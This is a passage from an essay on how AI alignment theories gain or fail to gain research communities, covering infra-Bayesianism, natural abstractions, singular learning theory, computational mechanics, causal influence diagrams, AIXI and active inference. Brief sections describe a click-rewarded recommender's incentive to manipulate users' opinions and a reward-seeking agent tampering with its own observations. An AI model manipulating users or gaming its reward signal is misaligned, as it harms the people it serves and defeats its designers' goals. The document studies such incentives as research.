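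Another reader objected to the pessimism itself. Random disturbances usually make a good situation worse, which is a reason to be cautious, but they improve a situation that somebody has deliberately made bad. Random guessing on a test with five options per question scores 20% on average, so random changes would raise the score of someone choosing wrong answers on purpose. An agent that always expects interference to make things worse would misjudge such cases. The reader proposed measuring pessimism from the random level instead of from the worst imaginable one.

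### Newcomb's problem

Matolcsi praised the theory for its handling of Newcomb's problem, but another critic thought this success was an illusion. In the problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is reliable, agents who take only the closed box end up richer. The founders originally solved the problem with the Nirvana trick, which imagines that the agent receives infinite reward if the prediction is wrong.

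| Choice | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Worst case | Worst case with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 (prediction wrong) | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 (prediction wrong) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A worst-case agent takes both boxes without the trick and one box with it. The critic asked why anyone would give the wrong predictions infinite value and then ignore them, when one could cross them out. On this view the theory contributes nothing, because whoever set up the problem has already decided which cases count. As evidence, the critic gave a variant where the agent can see whether the box is full. There the trick is consistent with taking one box if the agent sees a full box and with taking both if it sees an empty one, so it doesn't determine which the agent should aim for.

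Kosoy replied that a newer version of the mathematics makes the trick unnecessary, because it removes the wrong predictions directly. This is close to the crossing-out the critic had suggested. She thought it mattered more that philosophers' standard theories of choice assume the agent already knows how the world works, whereas a real agent has to learn it. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns to take one box when it plays the original game repeatedly, but it fails in some other games with predictors. An infra-Bayesian learner provably approaches the best reward in all of them, provided the outcome never depends on what the agent would do after seeing something impossible.

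She leaned towards accepting failure when that condition doesn't hold, as in the variant with a visible box. Learning requires an agent to discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. She suspected that nobody could have both this ability and perfect consistency. She then corrected herself after her spouse pointed out that a physicalist agent would take one box in a repeated version of that variant.

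The critic was right that the answer in the single game comes from the set-up, but nobody assumed the guarantee about learning at the start. Kosoy acknowledged that, at the time, no algorithm with a good regret bound existed for the more general setting in which some facts stay hidden. The critic agreed that the point about learning was a real insight, but expected learners to solve even the hard cases. They decided not to study the theory in depth because their philosophical disagreement was too large, apparently not because the notation was difficult.

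### Gaps in the theory of natural abstractions

Soares used the example of a gas to explain the appeal of Wentworth's research. With imperfect measurements, the best prediction of one particle's speed after a long time is a standard probability distribution set by the gas's average energy. Extra intelligence doesn't improve this prediction unless it is enough to simulate the whole gas exactly. A superintelligence would therefore need the concept of energy, or an equivalent, just as people do. Wentworth hoped that many everyday concepts, such as trees and windows, are similar.

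Soares and the three critics all objected that the theorems applied only to infinitely many variables. Soares wrote that "there are only finitely many windows!" He also saw a gap in the argument that distant parts of the world affect each other only through a small amount of information. Even if they do, a short summary may not capture what a local observation reveals about that information. Wentworth agreed that the gap was large and thanked him.

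Wentworth also accepted much of the critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner. He was already working on finite systems, which he later admitted were harder than he expected, and he thought he had been overexcited in making one of his claims. The critics had also noted that his definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. He answered that physical space supplies a natural division into neighbouring patches. One of the critics replied that physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes distant patches together.

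The critics also complained that almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, no major experiment had tested it. Wentworth had run some simple checks on image-recognition networks. But he wanted to find the right answers quickly, and thought the details he hadn't worked out were what made experiments hard to interpret.

Later work has repaired some of this. Natural latents are defined for as few as two variables and allow for small errors, so the theory no longer needs an infinite world. *Natural Latents* gives an informal argument that different minds might arrive at the same latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observables, so a mind with little room for information should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that each part of the data reveals, so a mind with missing data should also tend to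 use it. The paper applies the same idea to science. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, its natural latents over those parts will still have counterparts in a new theory that explains how the parts interact.

Other objections still stand. Soares expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow an enormous number of natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind used would depend on its design, training and goals. A reader pointed out that the number three doesn't seem to fit the definition, because one can't learn from a rug, a sweater or a bottle alone that there are three things on the floor. Another reader thought the theory needed to explain which abstractions a mind can learn, and how much data and computation this takes.

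One of the three critics later stood by the critique but wished they had communicated their overall doubts more clearly, since they and Wentworth hadn't seemed to disagree much in the comments. The critic also had the impression that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than before. That was probably before the 2025 paper appeared, in which case many of those who lost interest had rejected an earlier and weaker theory.

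### What deep learning changed

Researchers developed much of agent foundations when no AI system behaved much like an agent. In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter described a talk they had given on the field at a university in Tokyo, which ended with a section titled "Does any of this matter?" The commenter thought most of the research programmes were still about idealised agents resembling AIXI, as they had been in 2014, and had not caught up with deep learning. They thought researchers should be able to ask whether Gemini updates its beliefs like an infra-Bayesian, or whether Claude's network contains natural abstractions. The commenter said they would love to learn all the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism, but didn't see how it would help to align AI.

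Some of the field's supporters share part of this worry. Gietelink Oldenziel looks for researchers who believe in theory but have accepted the "bitter lesson" that general methods using huge amounts of computing power outperform designs based on human insight. He thinks a lack of interest in how deep learning works in practice is a common failing.

One researcher has tried to connect theory with existing models. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, which weighs every program that could have produced the data. The researcher predicted that language models would be reasonably good at this kind of prediction without extra training, and reports that they are. The researcher admitted that the connection is very loose. The result also supports the theory behind AIXI rather than any of the four frameworks.

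Deep learning has made the question behind natural latents easier to study, since researchers can now compare the concepts of separately trained networks. Shallow Review's list of outputs on natural abstractions includes the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, the idea that capable AI systems converge on one model of reality. The evidence is mixed. Different image networks often develop similar internal parts, but researchers have also found networks with the same design that learned the same task in different ways. They did not need natural latents to find this out, so the new interest in the question has not brought many people to the framework.

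### Why a lack of results is weak evidence

Matolcsi complained that there were few results, but he also wrote that this was not surprising in retrospect, given how hard the problems were and how few people had worked on them. A theory with few people working on it produces few results, and newcomers who see few results go elsewhere, whether the theory is good or bad.

Suppose a pair of researchers has a 20% chance of producing an impressive result within three years from a good framework and a 5% chance from a poor one (these figures are invented). Someone who starts out 50% confident that the framework is good should lower that only to about 46% if the pair produces no such result. If ten pairs had tried independently and all had failed, the figure would be about 15%. Low uptake therefore makes a framework harder to judge, because a lack of results from only a few attempts is weak evidence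 against it.

Matolcsi advised newcomers to try to build their own theory first, which makes sense for each of them individually. He thought infra-Bayesianism was still only Kosoy's best guess, and that a newcomer's guess might turn out better. But if every newcomer did this, the field would have many frameworks with one or two people working on each, and none would get the effort needed to test it properly.

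His other objections don't depend on how many people work on the theory. If dangerous AI will be nothing like an ideal agent, a hundred more researchers proving theorems about ideal agents wouldn't change that. More people might remove the monotonicity principle, but until they do, it is fair to count it against physicalism. The explanation that able people looked at the theory and declined to adopt it can also explain only so much, because few of them looked. One LessWrong user observed that very few people could evaluate infra-Bayesianism, and that those who discussed it seemed reasonably impressed.

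Better evidence would come from people who have no stake in a framework, such as learning theorists who used infra-Bayesian theorems to prove results they already wanted. Some learning theorists already work with similar objects. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses convex sets of probability distributions to represent data that change between training and use, and derives limits on a model's errors. Infra-Bayesianism would look more useful if researchers on such problems found that sa-measures or Kosoy's regret bounds shortened their proofs, and less useful if they tried these tools and went back to ordinary credal sets.

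Matolcsi considered it another good sign when a theory solves a problem its founders were not working on. Suppose an agent values happy people, then reads a chemistry textbook and learns that there are only atoms. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its picture of the world. Kosoy built physicalism to make sense of simplicity and of the agent's place in the universe, but it also solves this problem, because a computation that the universe runs is still running after the agent learns about atoms. This solution requires accepting that everything valuable is a computation. That made Matolcsi uncomfortable, because such an agent wouldn't care if it simulated the moments of a person's life a thousand years apart.

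### Pockets of deep expertise

Gietelink Oldenziel has a more hopeful explanation for why few people might work on a good theory. He thinks small groups, which he calls "pockets of deep expertise", make much of scientific progress by building up very specific knowledge over a long time. Outsiders usually can't follow what such a group is doing. The group may have solved three parts of a problem but be stuck on the fourth, so it has neither an answer nor a technology to show for its work. On this account, infra-Bayesianism in 2023 looked much as a promising theory should after three years.

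He added that there are many false prophets, people who claim deep expertise but are either frauds or honestly pursuing the wrong idea. He estimated that 90 to 95% of academic science is predictably irrelevant or bad in other ways, and called this conservative. An outsider therefore can't use his account to judge whether a particular small group is worth joining, because a group that is wrong also looks obscure and unfinished.

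His answer is to think like a venture capitalist and make many very specific bets. If one group in ten has a good framework, a funder who backs ten independent groups has about a 65% chance of including at least one, and backing twenty raises this to about 88%. This is a sensible way to find a good framework but a poor way to build a community around one, because the money goes to new groups instead of adding people to an existing one. The funder also has to recognise the good group later, which takes evaluators who have learned its theory but aren't its founders.

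## Theories that came into alignment from other fields

Since 2023, some alignment researchers have adopted singular learning theory from statistics and computational mechanics from physics. The inventors of both theories worked outside alignment, so alignment work on them would depend on the people who imported them rather than on their founders. That work could continue without those people if researchers in the original field or others in alignment carried it on. The comparison with frameworks about ideal agents is imperfect, because the claims of both theories are about trained neural networks, which anyone can download and measure.

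### What the learning coefficient measures

Classical statistics judges a model's complexity by counting its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This works badly for neural networks, because many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. Models like this are called singular, and the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory to deal with them.

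Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data pin the parameters down. Suppose one accepts every setting whose loss is within some tolerance of the minimum, then makes the tolerance stricter. If the volume of acceptable settings shrinks like the tolerance raised to the power λ, that power is the coefficient. Here are four tiny models with one or two parameters, u and v:

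| Loss | Parameters | Acceptable region when the tolerance is 100 times stricter | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 1 | 10 times smaller | 1/2 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 100 times smaller | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 10 times smaller | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | 1 | about 3.2 times smaller | 1/4 |

In the third model, raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing, so the two parameters count as one. In the fourth, the loss is so flat near its minimum that the data constrain u only loosely.

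Watanabe showed that a learner who follows Bayes' rule prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly n × loss + λ × ln n, where n is the number of training examples and λ is a coefficient that is lower for simpler solutions. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 20. After 1,000 examples the simple one scores about 135 and the complex one about 228, so the learner favours the simple one. After about 14,400 examples the learner switches to the complex one, because n grows faster than ln n and the difference in loss comes to outweigh the difference in λ. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition. *Patterning* (2026) calls the preference for low coefficients among equally accurate solutions "internal model selection".

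### From Watanabe's book to Timaeus

Statisticians were already calculating exact learning coefficients, mainly to choose between models, when Watanabe's standard book on singular learning theory came out in 2009. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) traces this work from mixture models in 2003 and small neural networks in 2005 to deep linear networks in 2024 and factor analysis in 2025.

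Daniel Murfet, a University of Melbourne mathematician and an expert in singular learning theory and algebraic geometry, connected this literature to alignment. He set the research agenda that others took up. The Melbourne statistician Susan Wei had published a paper with colleagues in 2022 on why deep networks are singular.

The news page of Timaeus, the organisation that grew out of this work, gives the dates of what followed. In January 2023 Jesse Hoogland, a physics graduate who had been through the MATS mentoring programme, wrote a blog post on why neural networks generalise. In February Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel published an interview with Murfet. In June Liam Carroll explained the theory in five posts, the same month as a conference in Berkeley. The page lists twelve blog posts on learning theory before its first research paper, which appeared that August.

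That paper, by Lau and colleagues, made the coefficient usable on real networks. Watanabe's theory was about the best possible solution, which nobody can usually find for a large network. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Lau and colleagues extended the definition to whatever minimum training reaches, and this version is called the local learning coefficient. To estimate it, a program makes many small random changes to the trained parameters, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and averages the rise in loss. The formula in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) multiplies that average by the number of examples and a temperature setting.

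Timaeus was announced in October 2023, with Hoogland as executive director. By the end of November, the researchers had held a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and a conference in Oxford. Their first funding was a $142,000 grant through the website Manifund. Kosoy later appealed there for money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing. By early 2025, Timaeus had grown from four people to eight and had about $2.5 million for the year. Its news page lists one paper from 2023, two from 2024 and twelve from 2025.

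Several of these papers report tests of the theory's predictions on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on varying numbers of small regression tasks. With few tasks the network memorised them, and with many it learned a general method. With an intermediate number, it learned the general method first and later dropped it for memorisation, which fitted the training data better. The researchers explained this by the same trade-off between loss and complexity as in the invented example.

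The number of independent groups depends on whether one counts work on the mathematics or on its applications. Rusakov and Geiger, Lin, and Drton and colleagues all published on learning coefficients without Watanabe or Murfet, so the mathematics has at least four sources. Most papers that use the theory to study what networks learn come from Timaeus and its Melbourne collaborators. Ji, Wang and Sun at the University of California, Los Angeles, are a clearly separate group, and the paper on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, may come from a third.

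### Doubts about what the estimates show

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learners, but people train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. A reader of the Timaeus announcement asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models. In many training runs, the loss falls in an S-shaped curve, but things other than phase transitions can cause that shape.

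One of the researchers replied that there are two kinds of transition. In the Bayesian kind, the learner's preference shifts as it sees more data. In the other, the path of gradient descent lingers near one solution and then moves to another. The researcher said that the link between them was not obvious and that nobody had yet established the Bayesian kind in larger networks, though it was reasonable to expect it there. Timaeus itself thought the strongest criticism was that nobody knew how common phase transitions were or whether they made a good target for alignment. In September 2026, in one part of *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), Levine was still asking mathematicians the broader question of which of the many algorithms that fit the training data is the one that training selects.

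Another doubt is whether the theory's central quantities can be estimated at sufficient scale, which Timaeus named as a main uncertainty in February 2024. A year later it said that a few hundred samples often gave consistent results even for models with billions of parameters. But consistent estimates may still measure the wrong thing. The coefficient describes the immediate surroundings of the trained network, as Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They found that the sampler's usual settings at this scale moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they confined the changes enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the sampler's starting assumptions.

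They also asked whether the coefficient measures anything beyond ordinary curvature, or how steeply the loss rises in each direction. When the loss is shaped like a parabola, each direction adds ½ × k/(1 + k) to the estimate, where k grows with the curvature and with the square of how far the sampler moves. A direction with k = 1/9 adds 0.05. If the sampler moves three times as far, k becomes 1 and the same direction adds 0.25. The estimate therefore depends partly on the sampler's settings, and anyone who knows the curvature can calculate these contributions without singular learning theory.

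Ji and colleagues tested the coefficient on Pythia-1B, an open language model that had partly learned to close nested brackets. They identified the components that did this by switching components off, then measured all 144 at 154 points in training. Changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in its importance, with a typical rank correlation of 0.51, but this mostly reflected a trend across the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, distinguished the components better, but it did not detect the growth of a component that was already part of the bracket mechanism. One model and one task can't settle the matter, but an outside group ran this test on a model it had not built, and infra-Bayesianism and natural latents have mostly lacked such tests.

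### Belief states

Computational mechanics studies how well an observer can predict a process with hidden states. Suppose a machine is in state X or Y, and the observer sees only the letters it prints. It prints "a" 90% of the time in X and 30% of the time in Y. An observer who starts at 50% for each state and sees an "a" should move to 75% for X, and then allow for the chance that the machine has changed state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

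With two hidden states, every possible belief is a point on a line between "certainly X" and "certainly Y", and with three states it is a point in a triangle. For some machines, an observer can reach only certain points, which form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researcher can calculate this pattern from the machine's rules before training anything.

Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues used this to predict that the same pattern would appear inside a transformer. They trained one to predict the next symbol in the output of such a machine. A linear map from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it reads a sequence, reproduced the fractal, although the training data did not include the hidden states. Researchers call this arrangement belief-state geometry.

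### From Davis to Simplex

James Crutchfield, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, developed computational mechanics with his students and colleagues. Papers on transformers draw on his 2012 account of the theory, his 2015 work with Barnett on machines that turn inputs into outputs, and his 2021 papers with Jurgens on the geometry of belief states. Riechers earned his doctorate in theoretical physics at Davis and then, according to MATS, spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore. According to Simplex's leadership page, Shai came from neuroscience, earned his doctorate at Caltech and did research at Stanford.

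Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex in 2024, and their paper on belief-state geometry went to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That September they explained computational mechanics in AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024). In a funding proposal on Manifund that relied on theoretical work Riechers had led, Simplex planned to apply the theory to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Simplex had a grant from Astera, a foundation that supports science, by August 2025, when Mahalingam interviewed both founders in *Understanding intelligence* (2025). In March 2026 it was advertising for a research scientist in California.

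Follow-up experiments have complicated the first result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that only the final layer of a transformer matches the predicted fractal. An earlier stage has a different one, because the network's attention mechanism can combine past symbols only in certain ways. The theory therefore predicts the network's final representation, but researchers also need to know the network's design to explain the steps leading to it.

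Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, brought the theory closer to agent foundations. They modelled two agents as machines with hidden states, each taking the other's actions as input. If each agent has three hidden states and three actions, a single belief about the pair can need 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 10. A transformer trained on the agents' joint behaviour kept the two beliefs separate. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, the transformer's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the right answer for that history.

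Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that two such agents in a loop can produce any joint sequence of events, so their definition needs a further condition to distinguish agents from anything else. Cartesian frames are similarly unconstrained, since many different tables can describe the same world. Ehrlich and colleagues, however, could say when dividing a system into agents saves dimensions, and then check whether a trained network divides it that way.

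All four people who wrote the paper have posts outside Simplex, which makes them a second group. They are linked to the first through Alexander Boyd, who also belongs to the Beyond Institute for Theoretical Science, which Riechers co-founded.

The main reason for doubt is that these networks learned from artificial data. Someone who builds the hidden machine knows which fractal to look for, but nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so there is no answer to compare with a language model's activations. Ehrlich and colleagues describe their results as groundwork for studying models trained on real data. They also found that the separate beliefs could break down when the network saw only a simplified version of the agents' behaviour. Text is a very simplified record of what its writers do and think, so this may be the usual case. They also had trouble steering the network's predictions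 for some of the processes.

### Old literature or new experiments

Experiments may have driven the spread of both theories, because people adopt a theory when it gives them something to measure. Another possible explanation is that both already had decades of proofs and people who understood them when they entered alignment, so newcomers never had to rely on one founder.

For singular learning theory, the order of events initially favours the second reading. The conference, the explanatory posts and the interview with Murfet all came before the paper by Lau and colleagues. The organisers had no practical way yet to measure the coefficient on large networks, and came for the mathematics and an expert willing to teach it. That mathematics draws on algebraic geometry, which is at least as forbidding as anything in infra-Bayesianism, but that didn't stop people. This is some evidence against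 blaming notation for the fate of the other frameworks.

The theory had been in print for 14 years by then, however, and had hardly influenced alignment, so an old literature can't have been enough either. Most of the growth in papers and money came after 2023, when engineers could estimate the coefficient without knowing how Watanabe proved his theorems. According to Timaeus, anyone who can train a model can also sample from the region around it. This did roughly for engineers what Liebig's glass bulbs did for chemistry students, although Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the estimates are less reliable than the bulbs' measurements.

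The experiments also needed the old literature, because Timaeus's researchers checked their estimator on models whose exact coefficient was already known. Without such cases, it is difficult to tell whether the sampler has run long enough. Statisticians have also started to use the alignment research. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) continues Watanabe and Aoyagi's line of work and mentions the research on attention heads as another use for the coefficients it bounds.

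Computational mechanics fits the first reading better, since the experiment on transformers came at the start of Simplex. But an outsider could hardly have designed the experiment, because its prediction depended on the theory of belief states that Crutchfield's group had developed. Riechers brought his training in that theory with him, as Murfet had brought his own.

The two readings therefore explain different steps in the model of recruitment. An inherited literature made the theories easier to learn without the people who brought them into alignment, and measurement gave newcomers work to do. Infra-Bayesianism could also have drawn on imprecise probability, but its founders didn't build on that field's vocabulary and published no experiment for years. Mechanistic interpretability had no old body of theorems but grew quickly with experiments and lists of open problems, so an inherited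 literature doesn't seem to be necessary for growth.

This comparison covers only two theories, both included because they spread. Other researchers have surely brought theories from their old fields into alignment without interesting anyone, and those attempts leave few traces. The two theories here also had early funding, so it is impossible to say how many people would have stayed for the mathematics alone.

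### The new centres

Murfet eventually gave up his tenured post to direct research at Timaeus. In 2026 he, Hoogland and other Timaeus staff joined Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30 staff within its first couple of months. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to use AI systems for much of the research. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, awarded it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is about 400 times what Kosoy's group spent in a year.

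Singular learning theory is only one of Resolution's interests, which also include debate, game theory and computational mechanics. Research directors will have a good deal of freedom, but they report to Irving, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that it will have only one funder at first. If Irving or the funder lost interest, most of the people who apply the theory to alignment might have to look for other work at the same time. Statisticians would keep calculating coefficients, and groups like the one in Los Angeles could still use the estimator.

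Resolution's founders also wrote that they don't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and that recruiting experienced researchers might leave such people with fewer opportunities. In 2023 Timaeus hired research assistants and ran events for beginners. If nobody replaces those jobs and events, the theory could have more money than ever but fewer new people. The founders know about the problem and are talking to other organisations that focus on training.

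The founders also wrote that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. That judgement covers their own record, since they include the leaders of Timaeus. They thought singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but that it couldn't show what behaviour to aim for.

Computational mechanics depends on fewer people in alignment. Riechers and Shai lead Simplex, co-wrote its main papers and mentor newcomers together through MATS. Astera's *Adam Shai* lists Shai as co-lead of Simplex under one of the foundation's programmes. If both stopped, Ehrlich and colleagues could carry on the experiments, since they have their own theorems and trained their own networks. The group that Rapoport mentored is in a similar position in infra-Bayesianism, but it took its theorems from Kosoy and Appel.

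## Founder-built frameworks that gained research communities

The four agent-theory frameworks had no old literature to draw on, unlike the two imported theories. They are closer to theories such as causal influence diagrams, AIXI and active inference, which also began with one person or a small group before other people took them up. By contrast, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, in pure mathematics, still depends on its founder fourteen years after he published it, although he was already well known.

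### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph like Pearl's that also marks an agent's decisions and what it is trying to maximise. Researchers use it to work out what the agent has an incentive to do. Suppose designers reward a recommender system for clicks on the posts it chooses to show. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. A path then runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward, so the system may gain by manipulating those opinions. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, they remove that path and the incentive to manipulate.

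*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, proved that several rules of this kind are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a rule excludes an incentive, no choice of numbers in the diagram produces one. Completeness means that if a rule allows an incentive, some choice of numbers produces one. Newcomers therefore have a well-defined kind of problem to work on, because they can look for a complete rule for a new situation and check for themselves whether a candidate works. A 2022 paper listed by the Causal Incentives Working Group, with Chris van Merwijk as first author, does this for diagrams with more than one decision.

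Tom Everitt of DeepMind and Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute founded the group. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, and Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had published a version for several agents in 2003. Everitt and his co-authors first applied the diagrams to other people's problems. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) compares existing proposals for safe AI by drawing them in the same notation. For example, reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning both have an agent learn a person's preferences, and the original papers make it hard to see how they differ. The comparison gave anyone working on either proposal a reason to learn to read the diagrams, an approach close to what Thomas Kwa later recommended to agent foundations researchers.

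The group also kept the foundations of causal inference unchanged. Everitt and Carey start from a given list of variables, so a reader who has taken a course in causal inference needs to learn only two new kinds of variable. Garrabrant's factored sets do not assume such a list. His approach may go deeper, but readers have more to learn.

The group grew quickly. Everitt, Carey and colleagues' *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, which summarised the first two years of papers, had six authors. By the time Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) gave a tutorial at a conference on uncertainty in AI, the group had thirteen members at seven institutions, with five members at Oxford. One member was Matt MacDermott, who later proposed "Reverse MATS". The group also released PyCID, a Python library that analyses the diagrams automatically, and used its website to invite anyone interested in related problems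 to get in touch.

Many of the members were doctoral students, including Carey, who studied statistics with Robin Evans, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Ryan Carey*. Universities and their funders therefore paid for much of the work, and supervisors such as Michael Wooldridge and Alessandro Abate became co-authors. Kosoy had to raise a salary before she could hire a third researcher, whereas Everitt and Carey could work with people who already had three or four years of funding. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, but neither Everitt's job nor most of the students' places depended on it.

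Some of the group's research now covers the same ground as the agent-theory frameworks. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that presses a lever for food will stop once the lever no longer delivers any, while a stone falls the same way whatever its landing leads to. Readers can dispute this definition, like any definition of an agent, but researchers can apply it by changing the effects of a system's actions and seeing whether its behavior changes.

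The best evidence that the work could continue without its founders is *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which neither of them wrote. Lewis Hammond had earlier worked with James Fox and four colleagues, including both founders, on *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which extended the diagrams to games between several agents. For the 2026 paper, he joined Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and Sebastian Weichwald, of the University of Copenhagen, to ask when a group of agents counts as one agent. They concluded that it does when treating the group as a single agent helps to predict its behaviour. To make this precise, they extended causal abstraction, a theory of when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one, which had until then dealt mainly with models without agents. Garrabrant's definitions of a subagent address a closely related question about departments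 and firms.

This is only partly an outside extension, since Hammond belonged to the working group. In a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* lists the paper among several whose definitions need too many observations and experiments or rely on abstractions that are hard to apply. The foundation, which Hammond has helped to direct, offers funding for definitions that work in realistic settings. This makes the criticism unusually useful, because an outsider can see what is wrong with the current definition and who might fund a better one. Causal games also appear in broader treatments. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) adds players who are unsure about the causal structure of their own game, using an idea from a 2019 paper by Mauricio Gonzalez Soto and colleagues.

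### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, his model of an ideal agent, in a 2000 paper, which he turned into a book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2005. Alex Altair described the 2005 book as well organised but "certainly very dense" in *New intro textbook on AIXI*. Its readers had to know both algorithmic information theory and decision theory, so newcomers to AIXI needed about as much preparation as newcomers to infra-Bayesianism do now.

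Hutter supervised doctoral students working on AIXI from early on, first in Switzerland and later at the Australian National University, and in 2009 he published a list of open problems. His students included Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, and Everitt. Legg and Everitt later wrote *Agent Incentives* with three other researchers.

A third student, Jan Leike, helped the theory by working with Hutter to refute the claim that AIXI is optimal in any objective sense. AIXI favours shorter programs, but how short a program is depends on the programming language. Hutter had hoped that this choice would not matter much in the long run, and for pure prediction it doesn't. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for an agent that acts, it can make an arbitrarily large difference. A badly chosen language can give AIXI starting beliefs that trap it in a single safe action. Leike had time to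 work on this as a doctoral student, and Hutter, his supervisor, had a secure post and could put his name to the result without risking his job.

People outside the school also contributed. In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who had not been Hutter's students, asked what such an agent would do if it could tamper with its own observations. They concluded that a reward-seeking agent would choose to deceive itself. Another gap was that when two AIXIs share a world, neither has the other among its hypotheses. In 2016 Leike, with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, constructed a class of environments large enough to contain agents that reason about that class. Infra-Bayesianism starts from a similar problem, and MIRI's researchers chose to solve this one in someone else's framework.

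Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) describe their 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, as a gentle introduction. David Quarel and Elliot Catt were Hutter's doctoral students. Altair expected few new results but welcomed the book, and a reader who had just written a paper with Hutter found it much more readable than the first book, with fewer dry proofs of convergence. It also includes Leike's work, which makes it less optimistic. The textbook came last, 24 years after the first paper, so it cannot be why people took up AIXI.

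The community is still small and centred on Hutter. Leike and Everitt both moved on to other subjects, and there has been little experimental work on the theory because nobody can run AIXI itself. Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, did build an approximation that learned a few simple games, such as a simplified Pac-Man. But several people besides Hutter know the theory well enough to teach it, and newcomers can learn it from a book.

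### Active inference

Active inference, the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the gap between what the brain expects and what it senses. A person who expects to feel warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. Friston measures the gap with free energy, which sets an upper limit on how surprising an observation is, and proposes that the brain acts to keep free energy low.

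Early readers complained that they could not follow Friston. In 2010 the psychiatrist Peter Freed described a meeting at Columbia University in which fifteen brain-imaging researchers, including physicists and statisticians, spent an hour and a half on one of Friston's papers without understanding it. Freed then tried specialists elsewhere, who did no better. Kosoy and Appel's readers have reported much the same difficulty, usually with less mathematical expertise among them.

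Friston had advantages that Kosoy and Appel lack. He had already developed the standard method for analysing brain scans, so neuroscientists who found a paper of his baffling had reason to think it might be worth understanding. Students and visitors passed through his laboratory at University College London every year. One of them, Thomas Parr, later wrote the textbook *Active Inference* with him and Giovanni Pezzulo, a researcher in Rome. It is free to download and came out in 2022, about thirteen years after the first papers on the theory, so here too a community existed before the textbook did.

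New software appeared at about the same time. Most earlier programs were in MATLAB, inside a package that Friston's group maintained. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022) released *pymdp*, a library in Python, a free language that most students of machine learning already know. A user specifies how hidden states produce observations, how actions change those states, and which observations the agent prefers. The library then computes what the agent believes and does. Someone who can't derive the equations can still build an agent and compare its behavior with that of a rat or a person. The developers worked at institutions in Germany, Britain and the United States, and several belonged to VERSES, a company that pays people to work on the theory.

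The Active Inference Institute recruits people to active inference, and no agent-theory framework has anything comparable. In an account of its own history, the institute (2024) describes courses, internships, fellowships and a textbook group. One participant reports that the textbook group had reached at least its fifth cohort. A second textbook, for readers with undergraduate mathematics and basic Python, has circulated in draft among members of an institute project.

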